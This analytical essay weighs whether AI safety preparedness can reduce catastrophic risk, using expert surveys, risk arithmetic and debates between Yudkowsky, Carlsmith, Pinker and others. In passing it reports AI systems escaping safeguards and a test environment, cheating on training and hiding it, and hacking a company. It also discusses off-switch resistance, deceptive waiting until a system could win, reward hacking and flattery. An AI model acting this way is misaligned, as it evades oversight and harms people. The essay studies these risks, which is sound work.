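# Can Safety Preparedness Reduce the Risk of Catastrophe from Advanced AI?

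## The question and its terms

Preparedness for catastrophic AI risk is everything people do in advance to prevent or limit a catastrophe from artificial intelligence: technical research, company rules, law, and plans for response and recovery. People disagree about whether it can work, and those who already take the danger seriously disagree most sharply. Some expect safety work and regulation to reduce the risk. Others think only stopping development, temporarily or permanently, would do that. Still others think some risk will remain whatever anyone does, and has to be weighed against AI's benefits. Each group would give a funder different advice.

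Worry about advanced AI predates the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). By July 2026 workers at the leading companies were calling for slower development, according to CBS News (*Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI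 development*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development, to give risk prevention time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

### What the words mean

A catastrophe is very large harm, such as more than a million deaths. The threshold differs between studies, so their numbers can measure different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about outcomes that would kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion, or do civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Under that definition, a financial crash could count as a catastrophe even if it killed no one.

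"Existential catastrophe" is a much narrower term, covering only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The experts in that study put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. An earlier forecasting tournament, which the same paper cites, put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different outcomes over different periods.

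Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. An aligned system can still be harmful, because its developers, or someone who steals it, may intend harm. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Good's mechanism, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. Alignment researchers most fear AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

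An AI system can end up with the wrong goals mostly because nobody writes its goals directly. Developers make a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) by training it, which takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and computing time. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. In later stages, developers train the same network on examples of the behaviour they want, or let it attempt tasks while the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high score. People choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but any goals the model ends up with are a by-product, and nobody can yet reliably identify them from the numbers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*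 (2025) gives a standard small example in which developers rewarded an agent for points in a racing game, assuming that points meant winning, and the agent learned to drive in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race.

### Four claims that go by the name of futility

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without some added piece of preparation and *q* is the chance with it, the preparation reduces the risk by *p − q*. Tractability is how large that reduction is for a given amount of added effort, and futility is the claim that the reduction is zero or too small to matter. People argue for futility in four ways, and evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

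One route is to say that no measure could work, because a superintelligence by definition outthinks its overseers. Burden describes a similar formal result by Nate Soares and colleagues, about a machine that maximises a score and has an off switch. The machine will resist being switched off if that scores too low, and will provoke its overseers into pressing the switch if it scores too high. If the score leaves the machine indifferent, it has reason to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. This is a real difficulty, though as Burden says, it is unclear whether advanced systems will behave as maximisers. A control method that withstood a model actively trying to defeat it would be evidence against the claim that no measure could work, and stronger evidence the closer that model came to superintelligence. Not building superintelligence is also a measure, and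 it works by definition, so the claim can only be about technical measures. Extending it to all measures requires a further argument that people will build superintelligence regardless.

Anyone who claims that safety measures work too little to matter needs to estimate how far the measures reduce the risk and how large a reduction would justify the effort. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about both a world of business as usual and one with "pragmatic mitigations". In the first, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. In the second, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. That result could be used to support either pessimism or optimism, but it reflects expert opinion rather than the measured effect of any safeguard. Saeri and colleagues also warn that 10% is only a reference line, and that small changes in wording could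 push a risk across it. Better evidence would be a measured drop in harm, or in successful attacks on a safeguard, for a known amount of work. How large a reduction must be to matter depends heavily on the stakes, since cutting one percentage point from the risk of an event that kills a million people would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

The difference can also be negative. In the short forum thread *Are AI risks tractable?*, defun (2024) accepted that AI risk was important and neglected, but worried less about safety projects that achieve nothing than about projects that do damage, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up the development of dangerous AI. This objection applies to particular projects and has to be checked for each one.

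Another claim, that measures would work but companies and governments will not adopt them, is a prediction about people. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports an expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The usual argument is that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), doubts that the incentives have to be that bad. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country lowers the risk by rushing too. If the rival is going to wait, rushing raises the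 risk from 10% to 50%, so the country would have to want victory very badly to do it. Two such countries could settle into racing or waiting, depending largely on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith says this argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

When a company slows down to its own disadvantage, that is evidence against this prediction. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice compared with what some proposals would require. A binding law, or a rival that slowed down in response, would be much stronger evidence.

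On the last route, the right measures may exist and people might adopt them, but we will learn which ones were needed only when it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a version of this argument throughout their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Failures in weaker systems count against it when they resemble the feared ones and happen while people can still respond. One example is the incident behind OpenAI's September pause, in which an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. A record of evaluators correctly predicting how the next model will misbehave would also count against it. But neither that record nor a period without such failures in weaker systems could settle whether some failures appear only in systems strong enough to succeed.

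### Who holds what

Amodei argues most plainly that preparation is tractable. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold back a model that looks wrong, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks instead for pacing, which means slowing capability gains by rule without necessarily stopping them. But he does want the government to be able to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, so he is closer to advocates of a pause than the slogans suggest.

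In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Anthropic would notice in time. The objection is fair, and it matters that Amodei runs a company whose business depends on the answer. OpenAI's leaders share much of Amodei's view but have less faith in alignment. Their *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, and it proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

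Others think a pause or a halt must come first. A pause temporarily stops the training of more capable frontier models, while a halt has no planned end. The best-known advocate of this position is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky founded. Its leaders think that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, and their plan, as Carlsmith describes it, is a global pause followed by a long effort to enhance human intelligence. Some politicians make a similar demand. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman, calling in November 2026 for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Technical work can still be valuable if a pause comes first, since the purpose of the pause could be to allow time for it. Carlsmith, who supports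 serious effort on restraint, objects to advocates who would have the field all but abandon technical work.

The view that some risk must be accepted appears mostly as part of other positions. Carlsmith comes closest to arguing for it. He says that an international regime strong enough to stop AI development might also concentrate power dangerously or give authoritarian states an advantage. He allows that these harms could outweigh the benefit of the restraint that is actually achievable, while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Even Yudkowsky once wrote that he would accept a powerful AI able to carry out a pivotal feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks the actual odds are far worse. Almost everyone discussed here would accept some risk, but they disagree about how much and about what the alternative is.

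All of them differ from the sceptic, who thinks the danger is small and preparation therefore unnecessary. In the notation above, the sceptic thinks *p* is tiny, so *p − q* must be tiny too, while someone who thinks preparation is futile may believe *p* is enormous and *q* nearly the same. The two can recommend the same budget for opposite reasons, but new evidence of danger should change only the sceptic's mind. The Brookings commentary, from July 2025, is moderately sceptical. It calls the prospect of superintelligence remote, partly because there was then "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That argument is weaker now, since by late 2026 Anthropic had announced that its models had designed improved quantum circuits without human input between attempts. Brookings also grants that building superintelligence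 before anyone has made progress on misalignment would be extremely risky, so its scepticism is about timing, and its conclusion should change if superintelligence turns out to be closer.

### The parts of preparedness

"Preparedness" covers too much to judge at once. Carlsmith divides it into three factors in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk a given development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

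He pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows where its edge lies, and restraint stops the developer short of the edge. His analogy is a party exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The party can melt the slime with a heat-lamp and see some of it with a weak flashlight, but it has to be able to stand still until the slime has melted. Even a very good lamp is little use if the party can't see the slime or can't stop walking, and if there are several parties in the cave, it isn't enough for one of them to be careful.

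The claim that no measure could work is then mainly about safety progress, the claim that measures won't be adopted is mainly about restraint, and the fear of learning too late is about risk evaluation.

Carlsmith also separates how hard the problem is, which nobody controls, from how well civilisation responds. The overall chance of failure is a sum over the possible levels of difficulty:

P(failure) = Σ P(difficulty *i*) × P(failure given difficulty *i*)

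To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, 30% that it is hard and 20% that it is nearly impossible, with failure rates of 2%, 40% and 95% respectively. The total risk is 1% + 12% + 19%, or 32%. If better preparation halves the failure rate in only the hard case, the total risk falls to 26%. Showing that preparation fails if alignment is nearly impossible therefore doesn't show that it is futile, unless we are confident that alignment is nearly impossible.

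Carlsmith's scheme has a gap, because all three factors concern how people develop AI. He built it around loss of control, though he says it extends to other risks. A terrorist who used an obedient model to design a pathogen could kill a million people without any loss of control, and the toll would depend partly on vaccines, hospitals and working governments. Carlsmith puts general strengths of this kind under a fourth, catch-all heading, "backdrop capacity". The part most directly relevant to a catastrophe is resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whose exact form nobody foresaw.

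## Estimating the risk and how much preparation removes

An estimate of what a piece of preparation achieves compares the probability of a chosen outcome over a chosen period without the preparation (*p*) and with it (*q*). It should report both the absolute reduction, *p − q*, in percentage points, and the relative reduction, (*p − q*)/*p*, which is the share of the original risk that the preparation removes.

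Relative and absolute reductions can each mislead on their own. Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% and cutting one from 0.2% to 0.1% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the first removes a hundred times as much risk. The relative figure is still useful because people who disagree widely about *p* can agree on it. For example, two funders might both think a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction. If one puts that risk at 20% and the other at 1%, the programme removes 2 percentage points by the first estimate and 0.1 by the second. With about eight billion people alive, 0.1 percentage points is still eight million lives in expectation, so the second funder can consider the programme worthwhile even while thinking the risk is small.

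Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate both the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI and how much preparation would reduce it. Medical researchers can measure the equivalent numbers for a disease by giving a drug to one group and withholding it from another. Nobody can run such a trial on a catastrophe that has never happened, so expert estimates are the next best option.

### The Delphi study

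Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts anonymously in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. In the first round, the experts rated risks and could give reasons. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings alongside the comments, and could revise their own ratings. This format, called a Delphi study, lets people who misread a question correct themselves and makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk's figure comes from between 34 and 163 people.

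For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The top level was catastrophe as the study defines it, starting at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe for five of the risks were:

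| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 points | 58% |

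"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing. The reductions are approximate because Saeri and colleagues round the second set of probabilities to whole numbers. They report a 10-point reduction for dangerous capabilities.

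The panel expected fairly modest measures to remove roughly 40% to 60% of these risks, but not to make the world safe. It put two of the five risks at 12% even with those measures, and Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

Competitive dynamics has the largest relative fall in the table, which is surprising given how often people call the race unstoppable. The experts were asked to assume that companies and governments make the effort, which racing might prevent.

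Saeri and colleagues also turned the five levels into a score from 1 to 5. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the risk, with a median fall of 0.44. This is harder to interpret than a probability. Level 3 means up to 99 deaths and level 4 means up to a million, so a fall of nearly half a level doesn't correspond to a fixed number of deaths avoided.

All these figures are opinion, because the experts imagined the mitigations from a one-sentence description. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, and did not ask them which measures would work. One panellist expected current approaches to reduce the risk from misalignment only "by a relatively small amount". All 24 falls were statistically significant, with large effect sizes, but this shows only that the experts consistently believe mitigation helps. That is unsurprising, since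 the survey presented a world with mitigation alongside one without it.

The largest absolute falls came from risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that those risks may be easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that higher starting numbers may leave more room for a decrease. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The panel's starting estimate may also be too high. Its members are specialists in AI risk, and some of them volunteered. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do (people with a record of accurate predictions). The published interval around the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only how much the average might change with a different draw of similar experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

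Readers can reasonably use the 44% figure as a starting guess and revise it as soon as someone measures how well a particular safeguard works.

### Estimates of existential catastrophe

Published estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe are usually single numbers, with no separate figure for a better-prepared world. Two such estimates come from the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, published in 2023, and a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Common Dreams reports one by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, gives one by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger.

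| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters (2023) | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| AI researchers (2024) | Extinction or something similarly bad | None stated | Median 5–10%, mean 15–20% |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | AI wipes out humanity | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | 10–20% |
| Scott Alexander (2026) | Human extinction from AI | None stated | 20% |

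Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. The survey counted outcomes about as bad as extinction, which should push its numbers above the tournament's. The choice of average also matters. The survey's mean is at least one and a half times its median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The Delphi figures are means, and the panel's experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a typical member may well have said less than 21.5%.

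Risk estimates that cover different periods can seem closer together or further apart than they are. Hubinger's 10% is about three times the tournament's 3%, but his estimate covers ten years and the tournament's covers about 77. If the hazard rate (the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet) is constant, the tournament's figure is equivalent to about 0.4% per decade, and Hubinger's is at least 25 times as high. A constant hazard rate is a crude assumption, though. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years might think that most of the century's risk falls in that decade, which would make the gap between the two estimates much smaller.

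After these adjustments, a large disagreement about the world probably remains, and some of it may be about when superintelligence arrives. Many of the estimates may also be out of date, because the tournament forecasters and most of the surveyed researchers answered well before the AI systems of 2026 existed. However, Noahpinion says later, smaller surveys found similar numbers to the 2024 survey. Hinton's public estimate has changed little. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him in September 2026 about Hubinger's estimate, he called it "not unreasonable".

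### Errors to watch for

It is tempting to add up a list of risks like the Delphi study's. Eighteen risks of at least 10% each add up to at least 180%, which can't be the probability of anything. Treating them as independent looks more respectable. The chance that at least one of them happens is then at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But the risks are not independent, because they share causes. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one occurring would equal that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. The panel's numbers are compatible with anything from there up to near certainty, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure. They also note that an AI-assisted bioweapon could plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Adding the reductions for those two risks, 9.5 and 9 points, would count the benefit of a safeguard against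 bioweapons twice. A total above 100% is one sign of this error.

Another error is to compare probabilities of different outcomes. The Delphi panel's 17% for misalignment resembles Hinton's 10–20%, but the panel's definition of catastrophe doesn't require any deaths. The tournament forecasters gave a probability of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for catastrophes that would kill around 800 million people. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the definitions. The definitions must explain much of it, but specialists also tend to give higher numbers than forecasters, which probably explains some of it. To check whether two estimates are comparable, a reader can imagine an event that just meets one definition and see whether it would meet the other.

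People can also mistake a conditional estimate for a forecast. The panel's 21.5% assumes that nobody adds safeguards, and its 12% assumes that companies and governments do. A forecast needs the probability of adoption as well. If that probability is *a*, the forecast is

*a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *p*.

If adoption has a 50% chance, the panel's figures for dangerous capabilities imply a risk of about 16.8%. A campaign that raised that chance to 60% would lower the risk by 0.95 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction from full adoption. A funder of such a campaign should use the 0.95-point figure, not the full reduction.

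The reverse mistake is to use a forecast as *p*. Alexander's 20% presumably already allows for some safety work and regulation, and he might think the risk would be far higher without any such effort. Someone else might also arrive at 20% but believe that nothing anyone does will change it. The two would give a funder opposite advice despite having the same forecast. We can therefore learn little about preparedness from a single number, and estimates made separately for different plans, like those of the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, are more useful.

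### The case that the danger is small

Many sceptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, doubt that AI will cause extinction but accept that it could do enormous harm. After Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. According to IT之家, he worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Alexander wants better safety research too, along with an international agreement to slow AI down. Their proposals are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests.

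Pinker first argues that the extinction scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes something like omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in his own open letter that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that there is no good reason to expect improvement to stop just short of human level. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, much as a general factor links people's scores on different mental tests. He also reviews doubts about AI progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, which later models overtook.

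Alexander has the stronger argument on capability, but a general factor of intelligence doesn't refute the point about experiments. A system that could outthink every biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, which might give people time to notice. This delay would protect people less if the system could do harm using existing knowledge.

Pinker also thinks that scenarios like the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Yascha Mounk that he ranks the risk with that of aliens landing tomorrow, and that the fear comes mainly from science fiction. Kaplan isn't sceptical about the technology itself, and has suggested that general human-level AI may already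 be here.

They are right that intelligence doesn't imply a wish for power, but serious harm doesn't require one. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two writers who are sceptical about extinction explain the incident in Breakthrough Journal without supposing that the agents wanted anything. By their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and a virtually unlimited computing budget in a poorly secured environment, with its standard safeguards switched off. This explanation is mundane, but it is close to what alignment researchers fear, because training had produced behaviour that nobody intended. The incident doesn't show how likely such behaviour is to end in extinction.

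In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a more detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. One species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment, and they argued that AI was in no position to do any of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only after mines, shipping, power stations and factories were automated, and people could intervene at each step towards that.

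This is a good reason to expect some warning, and forecasters can track signs such as progress in robotics. But a checkpoint reduces the risk only if someone is watching and has the power to stop, and arranging that is a form of preparation. The argument also applies better to extinction than to loss of control, because a system that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive but no obvious reason to leave them in charge.

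### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some critics object to such precise-sounding odds of extinction and ask where they come from, as in the notes to Shermer's November 2026 interview with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). All the figures above are people's judgements, with no record of past extinctions by AI to base them on.

In 2023 Pinker complained that believers in the threat build long chains of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). A longer chain does make its conclusion less likely. If extinction requires four independent things to be true, each with a 50% chance, the probability is about 6%. But that is within the median range in the survey of AI researchers, and a 6% chance of extinction would be alarming. The probability would be higher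 if there were several different routes to extinction.

Writers in Breakthrough Journal who spent much of their careers challenging predictions of environmental apocalypse see the same habits in talk of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They think it distracts from tracing how harm would happen. Their best example is a 2025 RAND Corporation study, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. Ranking dangers only by their chance of causing extinction would put nuclear war at the bottom. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) likewise separates AI safety from AI doom. The objection is valid but limited, and estimating the risk of catastrophe separately from the risk of extinction, as the Delphi study does, addresses it.

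Their other arguments are weaker. They call misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. If the standard is what the developers intend, both models fail it in the same way. They also raise the harder question of whose intentions should count, given that armies are building AI weapons to kill. They add that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and that every prominent incident involved models under test. But the agents under test attacked a real company. And if safeguards are what keep the commercial models safe, then they remove much of the risk, and *p − q* is large.

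Prospect complains that the industry sets the terms of the debate and that journalists accept insiders' numbers without asking what they are based on. Hubinger works for a company that sells AI, so it is reasonable to ask whether frightening predictions also advertise the technology's power. But affiliation is a weak guide to what someone will predict, since Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks extinction extremely unlikely.

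Richards and colleagues also compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from a tiny probability, but Hubinger, Hinton and Alexander all give probabilities of 10% or more, so their arguments don't depend on the wager. The more practical objection is that governments and researchers have limited attention, and making extinction a global priority would divert some of it from existing problems such as surveillance and cybersecurity. To answer that, a funder has to compare what the same effort would achieve on each problem.

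A funder who gives nothing to reduce the risk of extinction is acting as if *p − q* were too small to matter, even if they never estimate it. When the numbers are doubtful, it is better to try several and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the funder from the earlier example would pay for any programme that cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points, and believes this one would remove a tenth of the risk. Then the programme is worth funding if *p* is at least 1%. The decision is the same whether *p* is 3% or 20%, so the funder's time would be better spent checking whether the programme really removes a tenth of the risk.

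## Testing the claim that there is only one attempt

A funder who wants to know whether a research programme removes a tenth of the risk has to address the argument that it removes almost none. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that argument in *AGI ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a human's breadth of ability, is likely to be lethal. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rewrote the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Jakub Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

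Yudkowsky believes that people won't align a superintelligence in the time available, because they have to succeed on the first attempt at which failure would kill everyone. He does not say that alignment is impossible. In the version of his list that MIRI publishes, he writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and he thinks people could work out the answers themselves given a century and unlimited retries. He also doesn't ask for perfection. In the online *Resources for Chapter 10* of the book, he and Soares define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

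The argument has four parts, and near-certain doom needs all of them:

- Training produces goals that nobody chose, and a superintelligence pursuing them would have no use for people.
- Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and learn too little from those tests about systems that could.
- Nobody will find a method that works on the stronger systems before someone builds one.
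- A misaligned system of that strength would win, so nobody could correct the mistake.

### Goals that nobody chose

Developers reward behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. *IABIED Book Review*, an essay on the arguments for and against the book, gives an example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the rewards did not favour the goal the researchers intended. Unlike the developers of the racing game described earlier, these researchers rewarded the right thing, but the AI still learned the wrong goal.

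Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting things that tended to accompany this, such as sex and sweet food. Once they were clever enough, people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let them satisfy those wants without having children or consuming calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained AI to develop similar substitutes for what its developers wanted, and to pursue them more directly as it becomes more capable. They think almost any such goal would give it a reason to get rid of people, because people use resources and might interfere.

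Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (listed among the critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*) that evolution had much cruder control than developers have. Evolution could shape motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas a training algorithm adjusts every connection in the network. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and introduce new test cases. *IABIED Book Review* still treats the comparison as useful, because one common way of training chatbots also has two stages. Developers first train a model to predict what human raters will approve of, then train the chatbot to score well with that model, so the chatbot learns from a substitute for human approval.

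The critics have the stronger argument here. Evolution shows that a process can produce minds that don't share its "goal", but it is a single case, and nobody was trying to teach those minds the goal. CoinRun is better evidence. Scattering the coins during training helps the AI learn the intended goal, but this fix works only if the researchers know which two goals they have failed to separate.

Clara Collier raises a different objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for Asterisk. She notes that today's models learn from human writing, and argues that their misbehaviour has looked human rather than alien. For example, she says chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that nobody really knows the motives behind a chatbot's behaviour. In the comments on his essay,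 a colleague cited a 2023 study by Sharma et al., in which selecting harder for predicted human approval increased only one of three measured kinds of flattery. The result is too mixed to support a confident explanation, whether human or alien.

If models absorb roughly human values, that might be enough to avoid catastrophe. People disagree about a great deal without wanting to kill each other, and few human ambitions require taking over the world. Yudkowsky used to answer that human values are fragile, so a future missing just one of them, such as the love of novelty, could be bleak. According to Harms, Yudkowsky now relies on this argument less because he expects current methods to miss human values by much more than that. A system might learn a goal that looks approximately right in training but is best satisfied by an outcome nothing like what the developers hoped for.

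The damage from a small error in a system's goal depends largely on how hard the system pursues that goal. The error does little harm if the system does a limited job and stops, but it could be fatal if the system searches every possible future for the highest score. It is still unclear whether advanced systems will behave like that, as Burden said of the off-switch problem.

### From systems that can't take over to systems that can

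Engineers usually learn from failure. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and the next plane is safer. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can make an AI system safe by running it, seeing whether it kills its operators and then correcting it. Developers have to train and test systems whose failures they can survive, then hope that the training still works in a system that could kill them.

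Yudkowsky gives reasons to think that the gap between tests and real use, which exists in all engineering, is unusually bad for AI. A more capable system has more options, so a goal that did no harm in a weak system could become dangerous in a strong one. The system may also know whether it could win a fight with humanity. If it is misaligned and knows it would lose, it has a reason to behave well and wait. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do once it could win.

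He also expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But a system with the wrong goal can score perfectly as long as pursuing that goal also earns the reward, as the CoinRun player did, so training doesn't correct it.

Researchers could deliberately provoke the dangerous behaviour in a weak system and study it. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only to the extent that researchers foresee the problems, produce them early, and find solutions that still work later. He guesses that about half of the problems would first appear after systems become able to deceive their developers. He assumes that deception is a typical problem and would therefore appear about halfway through the full sequence of problems. Nobody knows that sequence, so his estimate is unreliable, but it is reasonable to worry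 that some problems will first appear that late.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can't repair a probe once it has left, and tests on Earth only approximate the conditions it will meet. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its builders hadn't perfectly anticipated what it would encounter. In a reactor, a small error can set off a self-amplifying reaction too fast for the operators to stop. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for any flaw the defenders missed.

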